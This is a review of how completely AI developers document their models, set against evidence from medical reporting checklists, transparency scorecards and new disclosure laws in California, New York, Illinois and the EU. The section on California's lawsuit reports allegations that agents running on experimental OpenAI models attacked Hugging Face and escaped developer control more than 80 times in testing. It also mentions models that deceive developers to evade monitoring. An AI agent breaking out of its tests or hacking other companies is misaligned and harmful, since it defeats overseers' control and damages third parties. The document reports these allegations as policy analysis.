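An earlier trial of expert checking had a less certain result. In *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review*, Cobo, Cortés and colleagues (2011) randomised 92 papers at Medicina Clínica. A senior statistician checked the papers in the intervention group against the relevant guideline and asked for what was missing. Overall quality improved in 43% of these papers, compared with 20% of the others. However, the estimated gain on the trial's main measure, a five-point quality scale, was only 0.25 points, and the true gain could have been zero. The team called the benefit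 "not definitively demonstrated". Authors also followed the statistician's requests less closely than those of the ordinary reviewers.

Speich and colleagues overstate the 2011 trial's result when they cite it alongside the 2020 trial as showing a strong improvement in completeness. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* is probably too negative. It found no effect from checklists in peer review across 152 manuscripts, but it combined the statistician's reviews from the 2011 trial with the arm of the 2007 trial in which reviewers only received a guideline.

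### How strong is the case for checking?

Several of these trials measured the share of selected items that authors reported, so the table can show their results on one scale. It gives each gain in percentage points with its 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fits the data.

| What authors or reviewers received | Papers analysed | Gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
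| Customised online checklist (Hopewell and colleagues) | 197 | 4 | −2 to 10 |
| Writing template (Struthers and colleagues) | 37 | 7 | −5 to 18 |
| Reminder to reviewers of trial reports (Speich and colleagues) | 243 | 3 | −3 to 8 |
| Reminder to reviewers of protocols (Speich and colleagues) | 178 | 0.5 | −5 to 6 |
| Expert's specific requests (Blanco and colleagues) | 24 | 18 | 4 to 32 |

The trials used different lists of items, so their results can be compared only roughly. Still, they give fairly firm evidence that reminders and online checklists do not produce large gains, because the intervals for their effects end at ten points or below. They could produce small gains. Even two or three points might be worth having, since an email takes almost no effort to send, but most of the missing items would still be missing.

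The evidence for expert checking is much less firm. The interval for its effect runs from a gain that a good reminder might match to one that would make medical reports far more complete. One strength of the evidence is that the BMJ Open trial compared checking directly with a checklist requirement, since authors in both groups had submitted a checklist. Papers in the comparison group still lacked about two of the eight items after revision. Erik Cobo, a statistician, took part in all three trials of expert reviewers, as an assessor in two and as the reviewer in the third. The assessors did not know which papers had received the extra review, but the same result from another team would be reassuring.

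It is also unclear why the requests from the expert, a student, worked. He named the exact gap and showed how to fill it, which a general checklist can't do. But his requests arrived in a letter from the editor who would decide whether to publish the paper, so authors may have felt they had little choice. The trial cannot separate the effect of clear feedback from that of pressure. Strictly speaking, it did not test enforcement either, because no rule required the editor to reject a paper whose authors ignored the requests.

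This result may apply less well to AI companies. Of the 24 manuscripts, 22 described trials started by researchers rather than by an industry sponsor. Many of these authors had probably forgotten a detail or thought it unimportant, and a polite request was enough to get it added. A developer that leaves its training data out of a model card may be doing so deliberately, for commercial or legal reasons. A checker with no power over the developer could point out the gap but would be less likely to get it filled.

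A blank model card template is more like the online checklist than the expert's requests, so improving the template alone will probably help only modestly. Even a successful check of this kind covers only completeness, not accuracy.

### Can journals check papers more cheaply?

The student took an average of 87 minutes per manuscript to check only eight items, and poorly reported papers took him no longer than well-reported ones. The statistician in the 2011 trial needed about 28 minutes to read each paper and 41 to draft his review. At the time of the checklist trial, PLOS ONE published around 5,000 papers a year on animal experiments. At 87 minutes each, checking them all would take about 7,250 hours, or roughly four full-time staff. Some publishers can afford that, but a small journal would struggle to. Speich and colleagues report that the journal Trials has taken on expert reviewers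 for this purpose.

Checkers may not need to be senior. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* (2019), early-career researchers with some training and an online tool based on CONSORT were better than the journals' usual process at spotting inadequate reporting. However, the study measured only whether they found the gaps, and somebody would still have to get the authors to fill them.

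Language models could further reduce the cost of checking. *RAPID*, a tool that uses a language model to fill in reporting checklists from a manuscript, was about 92% accurate on CONSORT items and 84% accurate on 11 items from CONSORT-AI, the extension for trials of AI.

In the tests by Srinivasan and colleagues, the model missed 23% of the items that authors had reported. If a paper reported 20 items, a checker with that error rate would ask its authors for about five that were already there, and they might soon stop taking the requests seriously. The choice of model would matter too, since Tsybulnik and colleagues found some models much stricter than others. An editor could review a model's draft requests and delete the mistaken ones, which should take much less than 87 minutes.

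Letting a model fill the gaps itself is riskier. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts of published surgical trials. The researchers warned that polished AI text may make editors and reviewers less careful, and they recommended that a person verify every rewritten abstract before submission.

All these studies tested what a model can find or write. To learn whether models can replace the expert, researchers would need to repeat the BMJ Open trial with requests drafted by a model and check whether the authors' revised papers were more complete. Research on AI checkers is still scattered. *Artificial intelligence tools for automating assessments of reporting guideline adherence*, published in 2026, is a plan to review it systematically.

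## How completely do AI developers fill in model cards and system cards?

Almost every widely downloaded AI model now comes with a model card. Developers usually explain how they built the model and how to run it, but many say little about its limits or risks. The largest AI companies publish much longer documents, yet most reveal very little about their training data, and they leave out details that outsiders need to judge their safety tests.

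### Model cards on Hugging Face in 2022

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) looked at the 74,970 models that developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a model card, but those with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so someone who downloaded a model could usually find a card for it.

The researchers then searched the cards for keywords to see which of the standard sections developers had filled in.

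| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15% | 47% |
| Citation | 14% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2% | 9% |

These percentages exclude models that had no card. Only about 7% of all models on the platform had a card with a section on limitations.

Even a filled-in section could contain little useful information. When the researchers sorted the sentences in the evaluation sections by topic, they found test results in only 27% of those sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true figures may be higher, because sorting sentences could miss results in tables. Most of the results they found were averages over a whole test, rather than the results by group that Mitchell and colleagues had asked for.

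About 30% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the data, and 27% discussed limits of the model. Among the 100 most-downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning against using the model in production. Such disclaimers may protect the developer without describing where the model fails.

Few model cards had a section on environmental impact, and software wrote most of those sections. Of the 639 cards with one, 542 used the standard text of AutoNLP or AutoTrain, tools that build a model and draft part of its card. Automation could probably fill in other factual fields too, such as the training settings, but it can't supply results for tests that nobody has run.

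A basic model card takes little time to write. In one experiment, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes and was roughly 600 words long. Downloads of those models then rose moderately compared with similar ones. Most developers could spare that much time, but running new tests for the card would take much longer.

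### Have model cards improved since then?

Cards have become more common. According to *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), 67% of the models on Hugging Face had one. But the median card was only 238 words, about half a page, while Mitchell and colleagues had proposed one to two pages.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) checked the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) in January 2026 and found that all but two had a model card. Three quarters of the 500 had some safety-specific content, but only 21% referred to an acceptable use policy, which sets out what people may not do with the model. Safety sections often gave a general warning that the model might produce harmful content, without explaining how the developer had tested it or what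 had gone wrong in the tests.

Coverage looks much worse in a larger group that includes less popular models. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran an automated tool on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. The tool turns the information on a model's page into a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the model's components, licence and documentation. It found the following information:

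- the licence for 73% of models
- the datasets for 39%
- the settings used in training for 25%
- technical limitations for 17%
- an assessment of safety risks for 10%
- energy consumption for 19 models out of the 97,940

The figure for limitations is almost the same as in 2022. Erfan and colleagues left out the least popular models, which usually have the poorest cards, so their figure should have been higher even without any progress. However, the tool clearly misses some information, since it found no statement of intended use for any model, and Liang and colleagues had found many four years earlier. The low percentages may therefore be partly due to the tool failing to detect information that the cards contain.

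People who read the cards themselves find more content. *Learning From the Best* (2026) manually reviewed 18 cards of popular models and found that 12 had content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse, and 17 included sample code for running the model. The sample was small, and its cards were about twice as long as those of popular models in general.

Mamirov and colleagues also got higher figures from their 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and performance measures. About 65% mentioned a safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias or fairness, but often superficially. Only about 20% discussed interpretability, or how far people can explain why the model gives a particular answer.

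Estimates of the share of models with safety documentation range from 10% to 75%, depending on which models researchers choose and what they count as an answer. In all these studies, developers appear to document the engineering more often than the risks.

### How the transparency index scores companies

Many leading companies do not share their best models on Hugging Face, so we can learn little about these companies from the counts. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores such companies on what they disclose about their main foundation model, which is a general-purpose model that can serve as a base for other products.

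*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator covers a specific piece of information and is worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power; 30 cover the model itself and its release; and 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

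Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. They settled their disagreements by discussion, then sent each company its scores. Companies could correct mistakes or disclose more, and their responses raised the average score by almost ten points.

IBM came first with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. All three sell mainly to other businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. The average was 40.7, which Wan and colleagues give as 40 in their summary.

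Companies disclosed far more about their rules for users than about how they made their models.

| Subject | Average share of points | Example of what the index asks |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | How much data is there, and in which languages? |
| Usage | 25% | How much do people use the model, and for what? |
| Computing power | 26% | How much energy did training take? |
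| Impact | 29% | Which businesses and governments use the model? |
| Sources of training data | 31% | Which data did the company license? |
| Risks | 32% | Did the company publish risk tests at release? |
| Capabilities | 40% | Could outsiders repeat the capability tests? |
| Release | 69% | Is there a log of changes to the model? |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% | What may people not do with the model? |

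Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. No company reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model that saw those questions in training may have memorised the answers, and a high score in its card would then exaggerate how well it handles new problems.

Companies still disclose little about their training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reviewed 16 notable open releases in August 2026. None included the training data recipe requested by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

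The index credits companies for information published anywhere, so a company's score can differ from the completeness of its model card. Seven of the 13 companies wrote reports specifically for the index, and some of these reports contained facts the companies had never made public. A buyer who read only the card would probably find less. A company also gets a point if it says it lacks a piece of information and names who has it. This may help explain why Writer got full marks for usage even though no company published detailed figures on how much people use its model.

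### Did companies become more secretive in 2025?

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The three editions measured different things, so the change in scores alone doesn't show that companies became more open and then more secretive.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Indicators | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | The original 100 | The index team searched public sources |
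| 2024 | 14 | 58 | The same 100 | Companies submitted reports |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Seven companies submitted reports, and the team wrote six |

The rise in 2024 was partly due to a change in method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the same indicators but relied on the companies' reports about themselves. In these reports, the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which was a real gain in transparency, though one prompted by the index itself.

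In 2025 the researchers made several indicators stricter. For example, a company had previously earned a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however general, but now had to list the capabilities it trained the model for in the final stages of development. The researchers also added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney, and fewer companies agreed to write their own reports. Reports written by companies scored about twice as high on average as those written by the researchers. Some of that gap must exist because companies that cooperate are probably more open anyway.

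The average for the six companies that appear in every edition, however, rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025. Large gains by AI21 Labs and Amazon outweighed declines by Meta (from 54 to 31) and OpenAI (from 48 to 35). This is not a like-for-like comparison either, because of the new indicators, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on which companies are in the index.

Some of the decline was real. Wan and colleagues list facts that companies disclosed in 2024 and withheld a year later. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data, computing power and energy it used to train its model. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta's technical report on Llama 2 described which kinds of harmful behaviour the company had tried to prevent, but Meta published no such report for Llama 4. These changes are better evidence of growing secrecy than the fall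 in the average, because each one compares the same company on the same subject.

The latest edition listed on the website of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is from December 2025. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is newer but narrower, examining how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models. It describes progress as uneven and warns that developers increasingly share information in private. If so, regulators may know more than the published documents show, but that does not help purchasers.

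### A second scorecard with different results

Mamirov and colleagues went beyond Hugging Face cards and also scored the public documentation of 50 models, including closed ones from the leading companies. They listed desirable fields and gave the most weight to safety. Safety evaluation counts for 25% of the total score and critical risks, such as help with cyberattacks, for another 20%. A search tool gathered public documents on each field, then three language models rated the information as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority rating was used. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3.

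xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, while most providers scored below 60%. The documents lost the most points on three safety subjects, each worth up to four points per model, or 200 points for all 50 models.

| Subject | Points lost out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Whether the model deceives people | 148 |
| How often it makes things up | 124 |
| Child safety | 116 |

The documents scored less than half of the available points on all three subjects. All three matter to ordinary customers. A school choosing a chatbot, for example, would want to know how it responds when a child asks about self-harm.

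The result for xAI is hard to reconcile with the transparency index, where the company scored 14 out of 100. Much of the difference probably comes from what each project measured. Training data and other resources account for 34 points in the index, and xAI earned at most three of them. Mamirov and colleagues gave these subjects much less weight. They also assessed newer documents, including a card for xAI's Grok 4.1, while the index assessed Grok 3.

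The scoring may be another reason. Language models can differ widely in how strictly they judge the same document, as Tsybulnik and colleagues found with trial reports. A vote among three models should reduce some of this variation, but it won't correct the ratings if all three are too lenient. Mamirov and colleagues do not report comparing the models' ratings with human ratings, so the 80% is weaker evidence than the index's scores, which people assigned and companies could challenge.

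### How developers report tests for dangerous capabilities

Broad scorecards can show whether a system card covers a subject, but not whether it gives enough detail for a reader to judge a particular test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for this purpose and cited CONSORT as a precedent. It applies to tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. The 28 criteria fall into six groups:

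- **Relevance:** which danger the test is about, and what result would be worrying
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, and how people or software grade the answers
- **Elicitation:** which version the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities
- **Performance:** the scores and their uncertainty
- **Baseline:** how well human experts or another comparison group did
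- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind

Some criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 apply to any one test. A detailed report could help someone build a weapon, so the checklist allows a developer to withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publishes a statement from that body.

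In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the checklist they had helped write to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in spring 2025. Two of them judged most tests independently, the whole group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

None of the reports came close to meeting every criterion. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 that applied to one test, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met no more than 11 of 23 for any test, and Google no more than 5 of 19. A developer that copied the best practices in all three reports would at least partly meet 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully meet eight. Much of the information missing from one report was therefore information that a competitor had shown could be published.

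No report met the other seven criteria. For instance, none gave a sample question from a test, and none fully described how the testers had tried to bring out the model's abilities. Without that description, a reader can't tell whether a low score means the model lacks the dangerous skill or the testers used poor prompts and gave up too early.

Reed and colleagues illustrate the effect of these gaps with one example from each company. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models on six tests but gave no scores for human experts. Readers could see that the model had improved, but not whether it had become good enough to be dangerous. The researchers compared the model's scores with published expert scores and found that it beat the experts on three tests and may have matched them on the other three. One comparison was imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the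 test.

OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor, o1, both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology experiments. It used a multiple-choice format in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer. In that format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI stated which format it had used but didn't warn that it might hide a difference between the models.

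Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons without showing any of them. The questions could have covered textbook facts or difficult practical steps, and the same score would mean very different things in each case. Publishing one question, with the dangerous parts removed, would have shown which kind they were.

These three reports were probably among the best of their time, because the researchers chose companies that had published enough detail to assess. The results may be out of date, however, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google wrote the reports before the checklist existed. Anthropic's September 2026 system card, for example, is long enough to include the missing details, but only a new audit could establish whether it does.

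Publishing the checklist may not change much. It comes with a three-page template and sample answers, which should make it easy to use, but templates and checklists alone had little effect in the medical trials. An audit like this one could work more like the expert's specific requests if the companies expect the auditors to come back.

### Late and missing documents

Reed and colleagues noted that in spring 2025 some other companies had not released a report on their flagship model, so there was nothing to audit, while others had written too little about chemical and biological tests to assess.

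The transparency index gives a rough idea of how common this was. One indicator requires a company to test its model for risks before release and publish the results at the same time as the model. Only four of the 13 companies met it: AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. The other nine may have published results late, published too little, or published nothing, and the score does not distinguish between these cases. Twelve of the 13 published capability results in time, so most companies could have test results ready for a launch, at least when those results could help sell the model.

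Counting only the models without a model card misses some gaps in documentation. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, including an estimate of the emissions from training, but no technical report. As a result, readers did not get some of the information that Meta had provided for an earlier model.

Delays in publishing a card matter most for open-weight models because, as McCaslin and colleagues point out, releasing weights is often irreversible. If a late card reveals a serious problem, a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Even with a hosted model, customers may rely on it for weeks before they can read the card's results, as they did after OpenAI's change to ChatGPT in October 2025.

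In late 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 and its system card on the same day. OpenAI was also one of the four companies that published risk results on time in 2025, so the 2026 release is weak evidence about the companies that did not.

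## Do AI companies comply when the law requires disclosure?

The leading AI companies have published documents under the new disclosure laws, but outsiders often can't tell whether they have published everything the laws require. The laws on frontier models are so recent that most of the evidence consists of disputed allegations against one company, OpenAI. Disclosure rules for hiring software and medical devices have been in force longer, and compliance with both has been poor.

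### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law applies to "frontier developers", defined as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. "Large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have extra duties.

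| Document | Who must produce it | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large developers | Before or at deployment | The public |
| Safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review, with major changes published within 30 days | The public |
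| Summary of risks from the company's own use of its models | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

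A developer could fit the basic transparency report into a paragraph. It must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include error rates, differences in performance between groups, or anything about the training data, so a compliant report could omit most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted in a model card.

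Large developers must disclose more, but the content depends on a framework they write themselves. SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous and how it protects the weights from theft. The company chooses the thresholds and safeguards, and the law then requires it to follow them. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague, so that the company is less likely to break them.

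Developers may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks these rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with revenue of $500 million, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the biggest companies it is a much smaller share. The penalty clause doesn't cover smaller frontier developers, so they face no fine under SB 53 for failing to publish the basic report it requires of them.

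Earlier drafts were stricter. One would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators also reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million and added the good-faith exception for misleading statements, according to the committee's later analysis.

People who study the law disagree about how much checking it provides. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify what they say. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, and that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The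 advocacy group's description is closer to the law's text. The attorney general can investigate, and employees who report violations are protected, but nobody is required to routinely compare a transparency report with the company's internal records. The Carnegie report itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

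The first public accusation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk (Fortune, 2026). The group argued that OpenAI had promised in its safety framework to add safeguards against deception and sabotage by any model with this rating, but did not appear to have done so.

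OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had clarified in the model's safety report that high cyber risk alone did not require the extra safeguards. This defence may be right, but it shows a weakness in a law that holds companies to commitments they write themselves. If a company can explain an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces a release, readers can't easily tell whether it has clarified the promise or changed it.

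The second accusation is easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, which promises to assess each new model in four categories of risk and give it a tier from one to three in each:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control, meaning that an AI system escapes human direction

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported the Midas Project's finding that OpenAI had not published these tiers for any of its next three major releases: the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards had no sections for the four categories and used an older document, the Preparedness Framework, which does not assess loss of control.

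OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific legal requirements.

The outcome of the dispute depends on which framework SB 53 obliges OpenAI to follow. If it is the Frontier Governance Framework, the case against OpenAI looks fairly strong, because a transparency report must summarise the assessments made under the company's framework and their results. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers privately, but that would not meet the duty to publish a summary. If it is the Preparedness Framework, the missing tiers matter much less. Outside observers describe the Frontier Governance Framework differently. Forlini calls it legally binding, while the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier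 AI Systems* calls it a voluntary structure designed to align with state laws.

Both accusations come from a campaign group, and no court has ruled on either. But the September complaint shows that SB 53 has at least made it possible for anyone to check the headings in a system card against the promises in a framework. Checking whether the tests behind those headings were sound requires far more access.

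### A lawsuit under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken action against OpenAI over its agents' behaviour, not over the missing tiers. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face. The state opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September. It was also monitoring at the time whether AI companies in general complied with California's laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

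On 16 November the state sued. The heading of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 might still matter in the case, because unfair competition law can cover business practices that break other statutes. But the lawsuit doesn't directly test whether the state will fine a company for a deficient transparency report, and no such fine has been reported.

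CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes at length from the state's complaint, which alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, and says it answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit. If they are accurate, even an official with the power to demand documents struggled to get them, and a customer reading a system card would have far less chance of getting the same information.

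OpenAI may not have had to report the 80 incidents under SB 53, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but that term means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The other category that might apply covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks out of a test and hacks another company may meet none of these conditions. The committee's analysis shows that legislators deliberately limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

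Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether companies comply with the incident-reporting rules, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the reports, but with the information anonymised and combined.

### New York, Illinois and the move towards audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter bill, but the state rewrote it to resemble SB 53. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes the remaining differences as minor but meaningful. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act's main duties start in January 2027, so there is no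 compliance record yet.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. It has the same computing threshold as the California and New York laws. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit each year of whether they follow it. No other US jurisdiction requires such an audit, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that New York's legislature initially passed a similar requirement, but the state removed it after months of negotiation heavily influenced by the industry.

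Illinois's law takes effect in January 2027 with rules on whistleblowers and disclosures to the state, but the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits will test companies against standards they chose themselves, so an auditor could establish that a company ran every test it promised without deciding whether the tests were any good. The audits would still be a real improvement. In the OpenAI dispute, for example, an auditor could check internal records to find out whether anyone had assigned the missing tiers.

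California has also started to prepare for audits. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out audits covered by the law. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the law covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law.

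The laws establish a framework for third-party AI auditors, as StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports. They make it easier for California to require audits later, but SB 53 still doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Some headlines wrongly suggested that the laws require AI companies to undergo audits.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both. It had lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, Fortune (2026) reported. One expert told the magazine that stricter rules could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That may be part of OpenAI's motive, but audit rules that benefit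 a big company can still produce better information.

### What the European Union keeps private and what it publishes

The European Union's AI Act covers many more models than the American state laws. Companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU must make disclosures whatever their revenue. The Act also presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk", which brings further duties. The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply.

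Most of the detailed information does not go to the public. Companies must prepare technical documentation that the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request, and must give separate information to businesses that build the model into their products. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, provides a Model Documentation Form that covers both. The form includes the model's design, licence, intended uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Each field is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream businesses, and those businesses see less than the AI Office can.

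Giving these forms to officials in confidence is closer to how drug companies deal with a regulator than to publishing a model card. A company may be more willing to reveal its training methods to officials who must keep them confidential. But researchers can't count the completed fields, as they can with the cards on Hugging Face, so only the officials who ask for the forms will find out if they are mostly blank.

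OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the Code in 2025, while xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, but it still has to comply with the Act itself. Signing commits a company to a particular method of compliance, but it is little evidence of how well the company will use that method. In a letter to California that August, OpenAI (2025) argued that the Code already contained requirements similar to many that the state was considering, and recommended avoiding duplication.

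Companies must publish a summary of the content used to train each model, using a mandatory template from the Commission. The summary must give general information about the model, list the main data sources, and explain how the company respected copyright and removed illegal content. Companies can give less detail where commercial secrets are at stake. For text and images collected from the web, a company must list the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content it took, though the requirement is lower for small firms. If it licensed data from private owners, it can generally say so without naming them.

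A newspaper could therefore check whether a properly completed summary lists its website, but not which articles the company copied. Because the list omits most domains, a website missing from it may still have been copied. Copyright holders would have to ask the company for more information.

The EU's maximum fine for these duties is much larger than California's, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce the rules on general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and ultimately restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Companies faced no fines from the Commission during the first year, so what they published then may be weak evidence of how they behave when they can be fined.

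### California's rule on training data

California has its own training data law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available in the state to post a high-level summary of their training data. The law has no threshold for computing power or revenue, so it covers far more companies than SB 53. The summary must include details such as the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data.

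OpenAI and Anthropic posted disclosures under California's training data law, while xAI sued the state's attorney general. xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that training datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The company also argued that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Sokhansanj describes the law as modest and notes that the state had not yet enforced it.

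xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger against a law that required full lists of datasets. AB 2013 asks for a summary, and competitors can't learn much from a statement that a model used public websites and licensed text. But the more general a summary is, the less it helps a reader. A developer could address every subject in the law without naming one dataset that an author could search for. If a court accepted the free-speech argument, the consequences could extend well beyond training data, since Sokhansanj points out that companies could raise similar objections to other transparency laws.

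The EU template is more useful than California's law, AB 2013, for comparing companies. The template has set fields and a rule for how many domains to list, while AB 2013 leaves the format to each developer. AB 2013 also has no penalty clause, so the state would probably have to enforce it through its general unfair competition law.

### Hiring tools in New York City

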